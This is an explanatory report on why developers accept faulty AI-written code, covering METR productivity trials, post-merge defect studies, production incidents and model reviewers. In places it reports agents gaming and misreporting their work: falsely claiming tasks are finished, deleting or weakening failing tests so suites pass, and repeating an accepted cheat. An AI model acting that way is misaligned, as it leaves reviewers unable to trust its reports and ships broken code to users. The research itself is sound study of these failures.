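The remaining explanation is about the developer who runs the agent, not the colleague who reviews the result. It can lead to wrong acceptance because that developer usually decides first whether an attempt is good enough. The argument has four premises:

- The results of prompting vary unpredictably.
- Partial successes feel like wins.
- Effort feels like control over the result.
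- People continue past the point where it benefits them.

If all four premises are true, a developer will spend too long prompting, overrate the resulting code and be reluctant to look for faults in it. Each premise needs its own evidence, because the results could vary unpredictably without anyone becoming attached to them.

*Some thoughts on LLM coding* argues that coding with LLMs follows a variable reward schedule, in which rewards arrive without a discernible pattern. It says such schedules are very effective at cultivating addiction, and that people who think they are too clever to be affected are especially vulnerable. Its evidence that this happens to developers is the author's own observation.

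The experiments with repeated runs showed that an agent's results do vary. But on many tasks the same agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so the comparison to a slot machine fits those tasks less well. The variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 0.5. It is 0.22 at the one-third rate from 2025 and 0.09 at the roughly 90% that Anthropic's staff reached on routine tasks in 2026.

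If unpredictable rewards keep developers prompting, better models should weaken this effect on familiar work. But developers may cancel this out by giving better models harder tasks, where success is again uncertain. A high success rate creates a different risk, because after nine good results in a row, a developer has less reason to expect a fault in the tenth.

Thomas's essay focuses on how results feel. It starts from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task that matches a person's skill and gives clear signs of how well they are doing. Gambling researchers use "dark flow" for a similar absorption at slot machines, where those signs are misleading. The misleading signs include the losses disguised as wins described earlier, which occur because a modern machine can run up to 20 lines of symbols at once. Thomas cites research in which players reacted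 physically to these losses much as they did to real wins.

Thomas argues that watching a busy agent can likewise make a developer feel productive long before anyone knows whether the code is good. The essay quotes Ronacher, whose account of review bottlenecks appeared earlier, on two months of excessive prompting in which he built many tools that he felt great about and then did not use.

There is some evidence that agents produce misleading signs of success. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got plausible but incorrect results. A developer who believes such a claim has accepted a disguised loss. But the physical reactions Thomas describes come from research on gamblers, and the essay offers no similar measurements of programmers.

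### Slower work that felt faster

The best-known evidence that AI-assisted work can feel more productive than it is comes from METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI, which usually meant the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

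The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At these averages, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it, but the developers would estimate that it had taken 48.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. Economists and machine-learning researchers, who had not used the tools on these tasks, were even further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The excitement of prompting can't explain their error, so at least part of the optimism may have been a belief common at the time.

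The trial also does not show that people accepted bad code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and the finished pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI. Some also said that using AI took less effort. A developer may reasonably prefer 71 minutes of easier work to 60 minutes of harder work, and may remember the easier work as shorter.

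The trial tested an earlier generation of tools than those available in late 2026. One participant expected the result to date quickly, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to cite it three months later. The same developer had withheld important or daunting tasks from the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, so the sample may have left out some of the work on which AI helped most.

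This problem grew in the follow-up experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect or slowed developers down.

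METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. The study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

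One participant gave a practical reason for refusing to work without AI, which might otherwise look like a sign of addiction. He said the tasks he kept out of the study would take him 20 hours by hand, but AI could finish them in 2. Avoiding the 20-hour version is good judgement if his estimate is right, but if it is as wrong as the estimates in the first trial, he may be avoiding work he could do just as quickly by hand. The follow-up has no data to check his estimate because he never submitted the tasks.

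### Skill, luck and superstition

Gamblers often feel that they influence games of pure chance. Csikszentmihalyi wrote of roulette players who develop elaborate systems for predicting the wheel, and Thomas sees the same false sense of control in developers who prompt agents. For example, a developer may feel in control when choosing between several designs, even though the agent selected the options and an experienced programmer would have considered different ones.

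*Some thoughts on LLM coding* adds that variable rewards encourage superstition. Suppose an attempt fails, the developer adds "think like a senior engineer" to the request, and the next attempt works. If the success rate is one-third, that attempt had a one-in-three chance of working without the new sentence. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from one-third to one-half, the developer would need about 130 attempts with each version of the request. Hardly anyone runs that test, so developers can keep using useless phrases because of a few lucky results.

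Unlike a roulette player, however, a developer can improve the odds, as the earlier experiments with clearer requests and repair plans showed. Even strange tricks can work. The essay cites research in which pasting the same prompt twice improved some models' answers. It explains that a model reads from left to right, so when it reaches the second copy, it can read the start of the request having already read the end.

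Developers can also choose which tasks to delegate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated that AI shortened the work by 6% across all tasks and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected to be substantially quicker with AI. This suggests that they had some idea of where AI would help, even if they exaggerated how much. The paper also estimated a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most, but in any group of that size someone will come out far ahead partly by chance.

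A developer's feeling of control is sometimes accurate. A developer who adds a missing fact, such as a shop's refund rule, improves the next attempt and can explain why. Rewording the request until something works is closer to following a roulette player's betting system, and the eventual success is weak evidence that the wording or the code is right.

### Continuing past the point of benefit

The longer people play a slot machine, the more money they can expect to lose. But a developer has good reason to keep using a coding agent when they can expect to gain more from it than they put in, as in the earlier example with a success rate of 0.8.

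The size of the benefit is disputed. Kwa (2026), in a note published by METR, uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The condition about quality is also a strong assumption, because code grew much faster than completed tasks in the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

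A developer can gain from agents over a year and still waste an evening on a task that the agent cannot do. The expected saving from another attempt shrinks with each rejection and can become a loss, as the earlier table on retrying showed. The gambling argument needs evidence that developers keep retrying in such cases because of how the rewards arrive rather than because they misjudge their chances.

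Most of the evidence is personal testimony. LeadDev reports that in February 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge called AI coding "genuinely addictive" and described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions. A commenter answering its question about working hours compared AI to a slot machine that people feed with tokens. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours. The longer hours could also have other causes, such as fixing faulty code after release or meeting the quotas for AI-written code that Thomas says some managers impose.

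In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when continuing to guide and correct the agent would take more effort than the task itself. A compulsive user would have difficulty making these decisions, but the survey relies on what developers say they do and doesn't record how long they waited before working without the agent.

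*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners about language models in general, including chatbots, and asked directly about compulsion. It distinguished between dependence (building a useful tool into one's routine), over-reliance (trusting it beyond its abilities) and addiction (compulsive use despite harm). The questions covered, for example, how often people had used the models for longer than they intended, had tried and failed to cut down, or had become irritable when the tools were unavailable. A licensed psychologist reviewed the questionnaire so that it would not suggest a diagnosis.

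Participants mainly described being dependent on the models because the models made them more productive. Some answers suggested over-reliance, such as consulting a model before the documentation or a colleague, although these participants still checked its output. Signs of addiction were less common. They were mostly difficulty moderating use or emotional attachment to the tools, and loss of control was rare.

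These results suggest that compulsion is not the usual reason people accept wrong code, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers did not recruit a representative sample or validate the questionnaire as a psychological scale. They also relied on self-reports, which may miss people who do act compulsively because, according to the addiction research they cite, sufferers are often unaware of the harm or play it down.

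Session records would test the gambling argument better. If it is right, developers will retry longest on tasks where an agent succeeds occasionally, even when they could already have finished by hand. If they instead stop once another attempt is unlikely to save time, and continue past that point only when they overestimate p, the chance of success, then better feedback could correct the problem.

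## What happens after wrong code is merged

The team behind the mail product mentioned earlier noticed only after the merge that an AI-written fix had broken the way people view their mail. The developer who described the case to Newman and colleagues said the change "would have introduced" the fault, so the team may have caught it before it reached users. Other interviewees said such changes often pass their tests, and that a person needs to know the product well to foresee the damage.

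A reviewer who spots an error can ask for a correction while the change is still a single diff. After the merge, someone has to notice the symptom, find the cause and repair the damage. Suppose the online shop merges the shipping function that ignores quantities, and it overcharges 40 orders a day. Finding and fixing the cause takes three hours, and staff need two minutes to repay each customer. The later cost of a wrong acceptance, L, was a fixed number in the earlier calculations, but here it grows with time:

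L = F + rt

F is the time to find and fix the cause, r is the staff time that each day of damage adds, and t is the number of days before the fix. L is 4 hours and 20 minutes if the error lasts one day, and 31 hours if it lasts three weeks. Undoing the change also gets harder over time, because colleagues may have written code that depends on the wrong totals.

Finding the cause of an outage can take substantial work at a large company. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Most are routine, but a few cause severe outages through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or wrong settings. The company tries to trace each outage to one merged change, and then to the lines responsible.

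### When errors surface and who repairs them

The most careful count of repairs is in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). It treated a later pull request as a candidate fix if it had a "fix" label, was merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Two people and a model judge then checked whether each candidate fixed a problem that the first change had introduced. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Studies that count any later fix to the same file can therefore greatly overstate how often a change was wrong.

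Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and also found that fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks. Both studies count only errors that somebody noticed and fixed, and some errors, such as a fault in a year-end report, could go unseen for months.

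The same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and people opened 27.4%. A person may have run into the problem and asked the agent to fix it, so these figures don't show that agents found most of the errors. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modify agents' code, but it counts every modification, including new features. In Xia and Miller's data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines.

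### How agents' merged code compares with people's

Three other studies compare what happens to code written by agents and code written by people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares commits within the same projects, and *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) covers production code at a company.

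| Measure | Agents' code | People's code |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days (Xia and Miller) | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Pull requests with a revert within 90 days (Kraishan) | 6.1% for Codex, 10.5–12.5% for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, 14.5% for Devin | 11.5% |
| Commits later reverted (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*) | 32% fewer for Claude Code, 34% more for OpenHands, an open-source agent | Baseline |
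| Reverts of C++ changes (*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*) | About 0.9 times the human rate | Baseline |
| Pull requests with a risky security pattern (Kraishan) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Serious security warnings per line (Xia and Miller) | 1.5 times the human rate | Baseline |

Agents' changes probably needed more fixes than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller found a 51% higher rate of bug fixes (confidence interval 6% to 116%). The first result is based on only 74 agent and 95 human pull requests that needed a fix, all from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker than those of late 2026.

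*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* casts doubt on the second result. After correcting for errors in how models label commits, it found that about one in four modifications fixed a defect, whether agents or people had written the code. It also applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data. Labelling commits mainly by keywords gave agents' code a 32% lower rate of corrective work than people's, while labelling them with a language model gave a 37% higher rate. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keyword rules mislabel messages such as "fix: update PHP SDK code style", which describes a formatting change.

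Reverts, which undo a change completely, show no consistent difference. Kraishan searched for revert messages in later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts he counted may have undone other work. That could help explain why his rates are about ten times the 1.1% that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports for Claude Code. Most of the agents' pull requests in his data also came from repositories with no human comparison group, which makes Codex's low rate hard to interpret.

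A low revert rate may also reflect hard work by reviewers. In the C++ study, AI-generated changes had 1.92 times as many review threads that the author had to resolve before submission. They also had about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as invalid memory use while a program runs. Some problems don't lead to a revert. By early 2026, memory use had grown to about 1.36 times its baseline in functions with much AI-written code, compared with 1.25 times in human-written ones.

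Findings on how long agents' code lasts before it is rewritten depend heavily on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports 88 versions of its comparison with people's code, 44 for Devin and 44 for more closely supervised agents, mainly Copilot. For the supervised agents, 42 versions suggested that their code lasts longer than people's. For Devin, the versions disagreed on whose code lasts longer, partly because one pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines.

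Early reports from GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. But GitClear measured total rewriting across many projects, which can rise for other reasons. Kraishan found no such surge within 90 days, and agents' code needed no more follow-up work per changed line than people's.

CodeRabbit, a review-software company, has reported about 1.7 times more issues in AI-written code, according to a headline in the source list of *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). That is close to the ratio for verified fixes, but the reverts and Kraishan's security results do not show a similar gap. The figure is also for issues, which are not the same as failures after a merge.

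### Security flaws and duplicated code

The two security comparisons in the table have opposite results. Kraishan searched added lines for eight kinds of risky pattern and counted pull requests with at least one match. Agents were less likely than people to write a password or key directly into the code (0.9% of pull requests compared with 2.2%). Xia and Miller used Semgrep, a tool with a broader set of rules, and counted warnings per line. They also found that agents introduced 10% more known vulnerabilities than people through the outside libraries they added. Neither study checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

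*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that projects merged or closed without discussion, and found that 98.53% left the number of security vulnerabilities unchanged. But that figure includes any change that removed one vulnerability and added another, and the study did not compare agents with humans.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) gives an example from hysteria2, an open-source project. Copilot introduced a risk of command injection, which lets an attacker insert instructions into a command that the program runs. A later fix, also made with Copilot's help, removed the risk.

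Evidence that agents duplicate more code than people do is weaker. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 39% said they now more often see code that rebuilds something the program already has, while 26% said less often, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Farrag found that 6.5% of review comments on agents' pull requests name existing code outside the change, such as a function the author could have reused. The share for people's pull requests was not clearly different. Both studies rely on what reviewers noticed, so they do not measure how much duplication remains after a merge.

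### Different tasks, hidden authors and more code

Developers don't assign tasks to agents and people at random. Using keywords, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* classified 55.4% of Claude Code's commits as bug fixes, 1.32 times the human share in the same projects. This could make agents look worse, because code that already has bugs may need further fixes whoever works on it. Developers may also give agents small, clearly specified jobs, which would have the opposite effect.

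Researchers identify agents by account names and signatures and count all other code as human, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If agents wrote 30% of the "human" changes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, and those changes needed fixes as often as the labelled agent changes, the rate of fixes for human changes would be about 1.8% instead of 2.3%. The agents' rate would then be twice the human rate instead of 1.6 times.

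Larger changes also have more room for errors. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents and found that differences between the agents in the number of quality problems largely disappeared once the amount of code changed was taken into account. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a risky security pattern, at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

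A team therefore needs to know both the share of its changes that are wrong and the total number. Suppose it merges 1,000 pull requests a month, and 2.34% of them need a fix. Suppose agents then raise the number of pull requests by 35.7%, the increase Chen and Stratton estimated.

| Pull requests a month | Share that need a fix | Fixes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.34% | 23 |
| 1,357 | 2.34% | 32 |
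| 1,357 | 3.68% | 50 |
| 1,357 | 1.72% | 23 |

At the same defect rate, the team has about a third more errors to fix. It would have to cut the rate by about a quarter to stay at 23 errors. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, so error totals may not have risen this way at the firms they studied.

Xia and Miller found more repair work in open-source projects as agents' share of the code grew. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were 8% higher. The odds rose by a similar amount for commits made by people alone. Agents' code may not be the cause, since a project in a busy period might use agents more and find more bugs at the same time.

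### Two failures in production

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause.

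Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, but the one on 2 March seems the most likely match. If so, the engineer in that incident accepted advice rather than a diff. Nobody checked the advice against a current source, and Amazon says its systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

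The larger outage came on 5 March, when shoppers could not check out for about six hours. NDTV reports 6.3 million lost orders and says that someone had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. These accounts don't show that AI had any part in the change.

AI's wider role is disputed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

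The accounts also differ on how Amazon responded. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that less experienced engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. NDTV describes a 90-day rule requiring two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems. That rule applies whether or not AI helped with the change, so both the rule and Amazon's denial could be true.

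The second case, at the software company sketch.dev in 2025, did involve AI-written code. As Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, recounts, a model was refactoring a program and moved a block of code to another file. On the way, it changed the word "break" to "continue". A simplified example shows why that matters:

```python
while True:
    order = fetch_next_order()
    if order is None:
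        log("Could not fetch an order")
        break
    process(order)
```

Here "break" ends the loop after an error. With "continue", the program returns to the start of the loop, and if the error persists, it writes the same message forever. In the real case, the endless loop crashed the system.

When a model moves code, it usually writes the code out again and can alter a word, whereas cut-and-paste keeps every character. The change is easy to miss in a diff, which shows the old block as deleted lines in one file and the new block as added lines in another. A commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on manual review to check the refactoring. An automatic comparison of the two blocks, or a test that triggered the error, could have revealed the change. Schneier thinks this fault is easy to prevent but the general problem is much harder, since a model can make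 an unrequested change anywhere in the code it rewrites.

### Bad patterns that later agents copy

A merged mistake can also become an example for the next agent, which reads the existing code to learn the project's conventions. If three of the shop's functions ignore quantities, an agent writing a fourth may reasonably do the same. Fixing the first function leaves the copies wrong, and someone has to find each one.

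One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that when models see an existing pattern, they "do that pattern again". Another said that older codebases often contain both old and new ways of doing the same job, and that AI can't always identify which one to follow. The outdated wiki at Amazon misled a tool in a similar way, through documentation instead of code.

Experiments described earlier support parts of this explanation. Agents often kept the errors in a previous attempt's files, and agents that saw an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem. Those experiments did not track how ordinary bad patterns spread through a real codebase. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the later changes to lines written by agents, so agents often work on code that other agents wrote, but this does not show that they copy its faults. People copy bad examples too, and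 the idea that agents spread them faster is still conjecture.

### Knowing the code less well

The other slow effect is that the team may lose the knowledge it needs to judge the next change. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that developers no longer have time for the "learning phase" in which they read code and understand it. Another said that the program changes so quickly that it is hard to know which parts depend on each other. Such a loss would matter because reviewers can anticipate some errors, such as the mail regression, only if they know things about the product that the diff does not contain.

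The survey evidence is less clear. A small majority found review less useful for understanding the codebase, but this result could easily have been due to chance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents became more autonomous, but feeling less ownership of code doesn't necessarily mean knowing it less well.

Older research links knowledge of the code to quality. Farrag cites a 2016 study in which parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a 2011 study of Windows in which the number of people who made only minor contributions to a component predicted its failures better than its size or complexity did. Both studies predate coding agents and report correlations.

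If agents do reduce a team's knowledge, reviewers will probably accept more incorrect changes. If 80% of an agent's changes are correct and reviewers accept 90% of those, doubling the share of incorrect changes they accept from 20% to 40% would raise the share of accepted changes that are wrong from about 5% to 10%. Nobody has yet followed a team long enough to show that this happens.

Xia and Miller offer indirect evidence. They compared the rates at which developers later changed or removed lines written by agents and by humans. The agent rate relative to the human rate was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. Less review could mean that the team catches fewer errors, learns less about its code, or both. The result was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics in the analysis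 together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

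## Model reviewers, required evidence and human approval

Most reviewers have no time to read more code, so a team that wants to catch more of these errors before a merge can add a model reviewer (an AI system that comments on or approves proposed changes), ask authors to supply evidence, or have people focus on the changes where an error would do the most harm. A few companies no longer have people review code at all.

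### A second reviewer helps if it makes different mistakes

The developer in the earlier examples accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. With a success rate of one-third, 69% of the accepted attempts are correct. Suppose the team adds a model reviewer that passes 95% of correct attempts and 40% of incorrect ones, and accepts only attempts that both reviewers pass. If their errors are independent, both pass 85.5% of correct attempts (0.9 × 0.95) and 8% of incorrect ones (0.2 × 0.4). The share of accepted attempts that are correct then rises to 84%.

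Two reviewers who overlook the same things add much less. Let m be the share of the developer's wrong acceptances that the model would also pass. Then

precision = pa₁a₂ / (pa₁a₂ + (1 − p)b₁m)

where a₁ and b₁ are the developer's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect attempts, and a₂ is the model's pass rate for correct ones.

| Developer's wrong acceptances that the model also passes (m) | Precision |
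|---|---|
| 40% (independent errors) | 84% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 100% | 68% |

In the last row, the model still rejects three in five incorrect attempts, but the developer would have rejected all of those anyway. Precision falls by one point because the model also rejects a few correct attempts.

If neither the human reviewer nor the model knows the online shop's refund rule, neither will catch the refund error, however many other faults the model finds. A model's overall catch rate is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to human review. A team can learn more by running the model on code that its human reviewers approved with errors someone later had to fix.

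A model that misses every error the developer misses can still save time if it reviews first, because the developer then reads only the 58% of attempts that it passes. Suppose the developer spends 25 minutes on each attempt, including 15 reading the diff and trying the result, and each wrong acceptance takes two hours to repair. The model's review then reduces the average total time per accepted change from 95 minutes to 83 if their errors overlap completely, and to 74 if their errors are independent.

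These figures assume that the developer reads as carefully as before. If the model's approval makes them accept 40% of incorrect attempts instead of 20%, precision is only 73% even with independent errors. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of respondents said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

Several models could also replace the person. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) proposes panels with different models and prompts that approve a change only if all the models agree. With the rates above, one model would give a precision of 54%, two would give 74% and three 87%, if their errors were independent. But the model judges in Iyengar's study often accepted the same wrong answers. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may fail to flag the same kinds of vulnerability that it tends to write, but doesn't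 measure how often this happens.

Overlap is probably greatest when a model reviews its own work. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Still, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. But someone who only verifies the tool's findings won't see what it missed.

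### How developers respond to model reviewers

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit's model reviewer that developers had replied to in 239 open-source projects, with data up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3%. They rejected comments about possible bugs mostly because the comments were invalid. For comments about maintainability, the more common reason was that the suggestion didn't fit the project's way of working.

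The study covers only comments that drew a reply, about 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit left in these projects. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, and one who finds it useless can ignore it, so the rejection rate for all comments could be higher or lower than the rate in the study. Acceptance rose over the two years.

A second study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), has a much more favourable result. It examined comments from agents such as Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 342 Python projects, and classed 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful. A comment counted as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub or said they had dealt with the issue.

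Marking a discussion as resolved is weak evidence that the developer agreed with the comment. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup, Bashi AI, whose GitHub settings blocked merges until someone had resolved every discussion. Under such a rule, developers who want to merge must resolve even the comments they reject. The two studies therefore measure different things, and the true share of helpful comments may lie between their figures.

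Cynthia and colleagues also found that the best predictor of a useful comment was a code suggestion the developer could apply directly. Developers were less likely to act on long and complicated comments. Among unresolved comments that got a reply, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose.

Neither study counts the errors the model reviewers missed, and those determine how many incorrect changes pass review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that seem sensible but are wrong, so developers who follow them introduce new problems.

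Most people who use AI for reviewing still like the results. As mentioned earlier, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. In addition, 68% said it had made them faster, and only 11% said slower. Yet people who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The survey can't show how far behind these reviewers would have been without AI.

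Newman and colleagues' respondents rated review before submission, by the author of the change or an AI tool, as the most helpful strategy. The author then sorts the good comments from the bad before a colleague looks at the change. The researchers did not test whether this improves the code.

### Evidence that comes with a change

Authors can also save reviewers time by supplying evidence that is quicker to check than the code. For a bug fix, they can start with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and include the results of both runs. In the double-charge example, that test should count charges to the card, not payments listed on the order page.

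The author should also list any existing tests that the agent changed. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that agents sometimes make a test suite pass by deleting a failing test or weakening what it checks. It recommends automatic rules that flag such edits, and says that passing tests give no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

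A test can also pass a single run by luck. In one agent's change at Bashi AI, a test passed in continuous integration but then failed three out of five times on an engineer's computer. A test that fails 60% of the time has a 40% chance of passing one run but only a 1% chance of passing five in a row.

A recorded demonstration, such as a video of the checkout or a log of commands and their output, lets the reviewer see the program run. A recording in which three €20 shirts ship free would show behavior that a reader of the diff might not think to check. But whoever makes the recording chooses what to show, so it is better evidence if the reviewer picks the inputs. It should also identify the exact version of the code, because a later edit could break the behavior it shows.

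An agent's trajectory is the complete record of its work, including its messages, commands, abandoned attempts and test output. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the trajectory helps model reviewers. Three pairings of model and harness each carried out the same 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the 339 resulting changes with reference solutions and wrote 882 comments about their problems. It then reviewed the changes without the reference solutions, and the team counted how many of those problems it found.

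| What the reviewer received, besides the project's code | Share of the problems found |
|---|---|
| The diff | 23.0% |
| The diff and the full record | 25.9% |
| The diff and a simpler view of the record, called Messages | 29.0% |
| The diff and an organised map of the record, linked to the evidence | 30.4% |

The full record helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Useful details are hard to find in its long command output, which probably explains why the shorter and better organised versions worked better.

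In one task, an agent's record helped by giving the reviewer a claim to test. The agent was adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects and lets developers supply their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in its record that the new feature would still use these functions. The reviewer tested this with a function that always returns 999. The library's existing conversion returned 999, but the new one returned 1, an error that looked like an ordinary result.

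Even the best version missed about 70% of the problems. The list of problems may also leave out errors that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overlook, because that model wrote the list, reviewed the changes and produced a third of them. When the team tested a similar way of generating comments on 100 human-written pull requests, the comments covered 81% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, which suggests that the list is reasonable. However, the experiment didn't measure false alarms or include human reviewers. A reviewer who reads a record could also adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions.

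Some teams also record which tool and model produced a change and who ran it. Voluntary labels can miss many agent-written changes. At Bashi AI, 229 merged pull requests carried an explicit sign of an agent, and Manji inferred from other records that agents had opened another 428. Reviewers disagree about how useful such labels are. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees checks every condition in human-written code, while another asks whether an AI-written change is needed at all. Others find the labels unhelpful, and in the experiments described earlier, an AI label had no detectable effect on reviewers' decisions or ratings. Reviewers would learn more from a note on what the author read and tested.

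The team should also name someone who will answer for the change after the merge. Respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those surveyed, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. A team should therefore settle the question before an outage. Naming an owner gives the reviewer someone to question and the owner a reason to read the diff before submitting it, although it doesn't find bugs by itself.

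### Size limits and risk

Large changes are among reviewers' main complaints, and some teams block pull requests above a certain size. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 18% of respondents had used such a limit or seen one used. A limit works well if it makes the author remove unnecessary changes or submit each task separately. It helps less if an agent splits one large change into pieces, because reviewers have just as much to read and may miss problems in how the pieces fit together.

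At Bashi AI, agents built a new look for the product as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the one below it. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven down into the lowest in 58 seconds. Because this changed the code in the lowest pull request, GitHub cancelled its approval, and the engineer had to approve the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files in a single review.

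Teams can also match the depth of review to the risk. Suppose, as before, that a careful reading takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of incorrect changes. If q is the chance that the change is wrong and L is the time lost later if a wrong change is accepted, reading saves 0.8qL on average. That is more than the 20 minutes spent reading when qL is more than 25 minutes.

| Later cost of a wrong change | Reading is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above |
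|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Never |
| 2 hours | 21% |
| 20 hours | 2% |

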